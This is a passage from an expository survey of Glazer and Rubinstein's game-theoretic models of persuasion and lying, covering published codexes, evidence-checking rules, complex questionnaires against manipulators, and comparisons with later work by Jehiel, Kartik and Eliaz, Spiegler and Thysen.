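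Truthful implementation is therefore impossible against such speakers unless the listener wants to accept everyone or no one. For any other goal, some undeserving profile is one answer away from a deserving one. The hiring committee can't succeed even with white lies, because each of the six consistent profiles is one answer away from a circular one. But the exaggeration codex would still work. If the listener wants at least m true facts and demands m + 1, a speaker with m − 1 still can't reach the threshold by changing one answer.

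So it matters a great deal whether people look at both halves of a rule, and the cake experiments suggest that most don't. Under the first codex, a subject with 001 breaks the rule that people who prefer chocolate cake and have an odd birthday must go to bed before midnight. Changing the antecedent, by claiming to prefer cheesecake, would have been enough to get in. Yet these subjects did no better than those with 101, for whom changing an antecedent would not have worked. Some of the successful subjects may have changed an antecedent, though. The 18 with true profiles 111 or 010 who chose 110 could have reached it that way.

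### Speakers who get help

The model depends on its assumption that speakers get no expert advice. A friend could work out on paper in ten minutes that 100 passes the hiring test. Every candidate could then pass by giving that answer, including the two with circular preferences, and decoys and circles of lies would make no difference. The model is therefore a poor fit for tests that people can prepare for, or where successful candidates talk to later ones.

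A listener who isn't bound by a codex could reason backwards from suspicious answers. Conradie and colleagues analyse this kind of contest, in which each side reasons about the other to a different depth. If speakers lie in their usual way, the listener never rules out the true profile. But a speaker who knows how the listener reasons can look for a declaration that normally comes only from profiles the listener would accept, and if one exists, it will persuade the listener whatever the speaker's true profile is.

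Glazer and Rubinstein offer their model as a "prototype" for theories in which the designer of the rules takes people's limited rationality into account. They don't claim that their procedure describes behaviour precisely, and Rubinstein also writes that nobody claims most people use this exact procedure. He thinks the experiments support its two central ideas, that people start from the truth when they invent a lie and that they respond to a broken rule by changing the answer in its consequent.

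This is a reasonable defence of the model as theory, and the experiments give both ingredients some support. But a committee that wanted to use the hiring test would need to know much more than these tendencies, because the same four rules that keep Carol out when she makes one correction let her in if she makes two or reverses a different answer.

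## How does the paper differ from other models of persuasion by the same authors and by others?

Any model of persuasion needs something that stops undeserving speakers from imitating deserving ones. In the 2012 paper, the difficulty of inventing a lie stops them. In Glazer and Rubinstein's earlier models, speakers reason perfectly but are limited by the evidence they can present.

### Evidence that limits what speakers can claim

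*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who has time to check only one of two facts. For example, an employer wants to hire a worker who did well in both previous jobs, but can call only one former employer. The speaker makes a claim about both facts, and the listener chooses one to check and then accepts or rejects. The listener can't get every case right, so he aims to make mistakes as unlikely as possible. This requires probabilities for the profiles, which the 2012 model doesn't need.

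The listener cannot avoid every mistake. For example, one worker may have done well in both jobs, another only in the first and a third only in the second. All three can claim to have done well in both. Whichever former employer the listener then calls, one of the two undeserving workers gets the same good reference as the deserving one. So under any rule, the chances of a mistake about each of the three workers add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle and use it to prove that particular rules are the best possible.

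Choosing at random what to check can help. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other. The judge wants to release the suspect only if this is true, but can investigate only one witness. Each witness has told one of three stories, and all nine combinations are equally likely. If the stories match, the lawyer has to misreport at least one of them, so a judge who tosses a coin to choose the witness catches the lie at least half the time. This judge makes a mistake in 1/6 of cases. If the lawyer could predict which witness the judge would investigate, he would tell the truth about that witness and lie about the other. Under the best rule without a coin, the judge makes a mistake in 2/9 of cases.

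With two facts, the listener never needs more randomness than a fair coin, and the best rule errs with probability at most 1/3. To see why the bound holds, let δ be the probability that the speaker is deserving. A listener who checks one of the two claims at random accepts every deserving speaker and at most half of the undeserving ones, and so errs with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. A listener who rejects everyone errs with probability δ. Whatever δ is, at least one of these probabilities is at most 1/3.

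In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), Glazer and Rubinstein let the speaker choose which evidence to show, and prove that the listener then gains nothing from randomising. Suppose a rule accepts some evidence with a probability between 0 and 1, and consider the speakers who have nothing better to show. If they are more likely to be deserving than not, the listener does at least as well by accepting them more often. Otherwise, the listener does at least as well by never accepting that evidence. Repeating these changes removes all the randomness from the rule.

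The outcome depends instead on which combinations of evidence the listener accepts. Suppose there are five independent facts, each favouring the speaker with probability 1/2, so all 32 profiles are equally likely. The listener wants to accept if at least three facts are favourable, but the speaker can show at most two.

| The listener accepts a speaker who shows | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| any two favourable facts | 10/32 |
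| two adjacent favourable facts (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5) | 5/32 |
| two favourable facts from the same group, where the groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} | 4/32 |

The first rule wrongly accepts all ten profiles with exactly two favourable facts. The second wrongly accepts only four of these, but it also rejects 10101, which has three favourable facts, no two of them adjacent. The third rejects no deserving speaker, because any three facts include two from the same group.

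Every rule makes at least four mistakes. To accept a profile with exactly three favourable facts, the listener must accept some pair of those facts, and therefore also an undeserving speaker who has only that pair. Ten profiles have exactly three favourable facts, and each pair belongs to three of them. A listener who accepts only three pairs therefore makes three mistakes by accepting undeserving speakers, and at least one more by rejecting a deserving speaker, because three pairs cover at most nine of the ten profiles.

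The best rule looks arbitrary because facts 3 and 4 are just as favourable as facts 4 and 5. The hiring committee's conditions R3 and R4 look arbitrary for a similar reason, since they block answers that undeserving speakers could also give.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the listener doesn't need to be bound by the best rule in either evidence model, because there is an equilibrium in which the listener still wants to follow it after hearing the speaker. The same is true in the 2012 model if the codex implements the listener's goal, because then only deserving speakers declare accepted profiles and only undeserving ones declare rejected profiles.

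The 2006 paper belongs to a project on pragmatics, the study of how people interpret statements beyond their literal meaning. The project also includes a 2001 paper on debates, in which two parties each try to persuade a third.

### Lies that depend on the wording

In Green and Laffont's model, the messages a speaker can send depend on the speaker's true profile but not on the listener's rule. Glazer and Rubinstein took the same approach in 2004 and 2006. Under this approach, two rules that accept the same messages have the same effect, however the listener words them.

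The 2012 paper is new in making the wording of a codex affect which lies a speaker can find. The three codexes for the unanimity test accept the same declarations but differ in which speakers can persuade the listener. In any model with fixed sets of messages, they would be equivalent.

Glazer and Rubinstein had already written about guidance in a 1996 paper, in which players who move simultaneously are given an order in which to eliminate inferior strategies. They proved that a designer can achieve the same outcomes with such guides as with a game in which players take turns and see every earlier move. Rubinstein mentions the 1996 paper alongside Li's 2017 work on mechanisms in which the best move is obvious. Both papers are about making a mechanism easier for everyone who uses it, whereas the codex has to make success easy for some speakers and hard for others.

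### Hiding the rule

M.R. found the right lie only because the hostess announced her condition, so the hostess might have done better to keep it secret. *Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) studies a listener who keeps the condition secret.

The listener asks a list of yes-or-no questions. Some speakers are honest and automatically tell the truth, while the others are manipulators, who abandon their true profiles and try to guess an acceptable response. The listener accepts exactly the responses that honest deserving speakers would give, and has to choose the questions so that no honest undeserving speaker gives one of these responses. The listener's first priority is to treat every honest speaker correctly, and the second is to make manipulators fail as often as possible.

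Manipulators don't know the rule, but they notice regularities in the responses that the listener accepts. A manipulator of rank 0 notices when every accepted response gives the same answer to a question. One of rank d also notices when, among accepted responses, particular answers to up to d questions always come with the same answer to another. These regularities have the same if-then form as the rules of a codex, but the speaker has to discover them.

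Glazer and Rubinstein compare the manipulator to someone trying to sneak into a party. At rank 0, the gatecrasher notices that all the guests wear military uniforms. At rank 1, the gatecrasher also notices that everyone in a white uniform wears a navy emblem. The gatecrasher can't remember any guest's outfit well enough to copy it, so they pick at random from all the outfits that fit what they noticed. A manipulator chooses a response in the same way.

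Suppose the listener wants scholars interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If the listener asks about each field directly, the accepted responses are 111, 110, 101 and 011. A manipulator of rank 1 notices that any accepted speaker who says no to one field says yes to the other two. Only the four accepted responses fit this pattern, so the manipulator always succeeds.

The listener could instead ask whether the scholar knows three books that each combine two of the fields: Richard Posner's *Sex and Reason* (law and economics), Lawrence Friedman's *The Book Club Murder* (law and history) and Robert Fogel's *Which Road to the Past?* (economics and history). In the example, scholars know a book if and only if they are interested in both of its fields. Those interested in all three fields know all three books, and those interested in two know one book, so the accepted responses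 are 111, 100, 010 and 001. Among these, the answer to one question never determines the answer to another. All eight responses therefore fit the patterns a rank-1 manipulator notices, and four of them are acceptable, so the manipulator succeeds half the time.

The best questionnaire against rank 1 cuts this to 1/3. It keeps the three book questions and adds four more, each of which only one kind of deserving scholar would answer with yes. One, for example, applies only to scholars who are interested in law and economics but not history. A manipulator who says yes to one of the new questions can work out all the other answers, which gives the four accepted responses. But the regularities also allow a manipulator to say no to all four and answer the book questions in any of eight ways, none of which is accepted. So only 4 of the 12 responses that fit the regularities succeed.

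Extra questions can hurt the listener. In another example with four deserving profiles, adding a question raises a rank-1 manipulator's chance of success from 3/4 to 4/5, because two profiles that shared a response now have different ones, which adds a response to accept.

### How far can a complex questionnaire go?

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that for any fixed rank d, the manipulator's chance of success against the best questionnaire falls to zero doubly exponentially as the number of deserving profiles grows.

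The proof relies on finding questions with no regularities of rank d. If every combination of answers to any d + 1 of the questions belongs to some deserving profile, then d answers never determine another. The manipulator therefore has to guess among all 2^|Q| possible responses, where |Q| is the number of questions. At most n of these are acceptable, so the chance of success is at most n/2^|Q|. The three book questions have this property for d = 1, so the chance there is at most 4/2³ = 1/2.

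Kleitman and Spencer proved in 1973 that the largest possible set of such questions grows exponentially with n. Since the number of questions, |Q|, is itself an exponent in the bound, the chance of success falls doubly exponentially. In practice, the listener needs far fewer questions. With 100 deserving profiles and manipulators of rank 1, 17 suitable questions reduce the chance of success to below one in a thousand.

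The result fails if the manipulator's rank grows as fast as n. You need at most n − 1 of the questions to tell n accepted responses apart, so a manipulator of rank n − 1 notices how their answers determine all the others, and always succeeds. So if there are only one or two deserving profiles, no questionnaire can stop a manipulator of rank 1.

With a published codex, truthful implementation is easiest when there are many undeserving profiles. When the rule is hidden, the number of undeserving profiles doesn't matter. The listener instead needs many deserving profiles, so that the accepted responses vary enough to hide the pattern.

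The two papers also differ on who has to lie. Under a published codex, some deserving speakers may have to, as Bob does, but no undeserving speaker succeeds if the codex implements its goal. Under a questionnaire, deserving speakers never have to lie, but some manipulators succeed by luck. A manipulator's true profile has no effect on the outcome, so a deserving manipulator fails as often as an undeserving one, and the listener can learn only from honest speakers.

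The cake experiments don't settle which account of lying is better. Subjects' success depended on their true answers, as the 2012 model requires, but some subjects reversed all three of those answers, which looks more like abandoning the truth.

*Complex Questionnaires* also relies on the strong assumption that manipulators look for patterns in the answers without asking what kind of person would give them. Glazer and Rubinstein acknowledge that someone who inferred profiles from responses could probably work out whom the listener wants. A scholar who realised what the three books have in common could answer as an imaginary colleague interested in law and economics. The listener therefore has to hide the purpose of the questions, and asking about *Sex and Reason* does this better than asking "Are you interested in both economics and law?" Even if the purpose stays hidden, anyone who sees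 one accepted response can copy it.

### Other reasons why lying is hard

Kamien and Zemel's 1990 paper on "tangled webs" treats a consistent lie as the solution to a logic puzzle. The liar has to assign true or false to many statements so that every condition on a list holds. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method always solves it in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from the size of the puzzle, whereas the hiring test has only eight possible answers and Carol fails because of where she starts and how she searches.

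In Navin Kartik's 2009 model, speakers can easily find a lie, but misrepresenting what they know lowers their payoff. They still inflate their claims, and listeners expect this. The 2012 paper's exaggeration codex also relies on speakers who claim too much, but they do so because a rule specifies which extra fact to claim.

Geoffroy de Clippel's work on behavioural implementation is more general. He studies which goals a designer can achieve when people choose in systematic but not necessarily rational ways, and he describes each person by a choice function, which specifies what they would pick from each set of options. Glazer and Rubinstein instead assume one particular way of reasoning. This makes their results more fragile, but it lets them say exactly how a change of wording helps or hurts a liar. Many of the later papers that cite Glazer and Rubinstein belong to the more general literature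 on implementation and mechanism design.

### Later models of limited persuaders and listeners

While Conradie and colleagues work directly with the 2012 model, other authors cite Glazer and Rubinstein more briefly and put the limitation somewhere else.

In *Communication with Forgetful Liars* (Jehiel, 2019), the difficulty in lying is remembering the lie. An interrogator asks a suspect the same question twice. Suspects who told the truth remember what they said, while those who lied forget which lie they told and assume it was one of the lies people usually tell, so lying is safe only if all liars tell the same lie. If suspects always want to seem as innocent as possible and don't randomise, at most one lie is told in equilibrium, and only by the guiltier suspects. When there are many closely spaced degrees of guilt, the interrogator learns almost the whole truth.

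As in the 2012 paper, the way the listener asks matters. Suppose the story has two details, and the second interview returns to only one. If it is always the same one, liars can give a standard false answer about that detail and adjust the other to suit their story. This fails if the listener chooses the detail at random.

But announcing a rule in advance can hurt Jehiel's interrogator. If the interrogator promises to believe anyone who claims complete innocence twice, there is an equilibrium in which everyone makes that claim. Liars still forget what they said the first time, but since they all tell the same lie, they guess it correctly and repeat it. Jehiel discusses *Complex Questionnaires* in a footnote and notes that the constraints on its speakers are unrelated to memory.

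Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen (2019), in *Strategic Interpretations*, cite the 2012 and 2014 papers as showing that a rational listener can build intricate mechanisms to exploit a speaker's limited ability to misrepresent the facts. In their own model, it is the listener who can't interpret a message without help, and the speaker chooses which parts to explain.

Suppose a message has two parts, each either 1 or 0. In the good case, where the listener ought to accept, the speaker sends 11 and explains one part at random. In the bad case, where the listener ought to reject, the speaker sends 10 or 01 with equal probability and explains only the part that is 1. The listener always sees a 1 and knows that this part is always 1 in the good case but only half the time in the bad case. The listener doesn't consider why the speaker left the other part unexplained. If the initial probability of the good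 case is at least 1/3, the listener always accepts.
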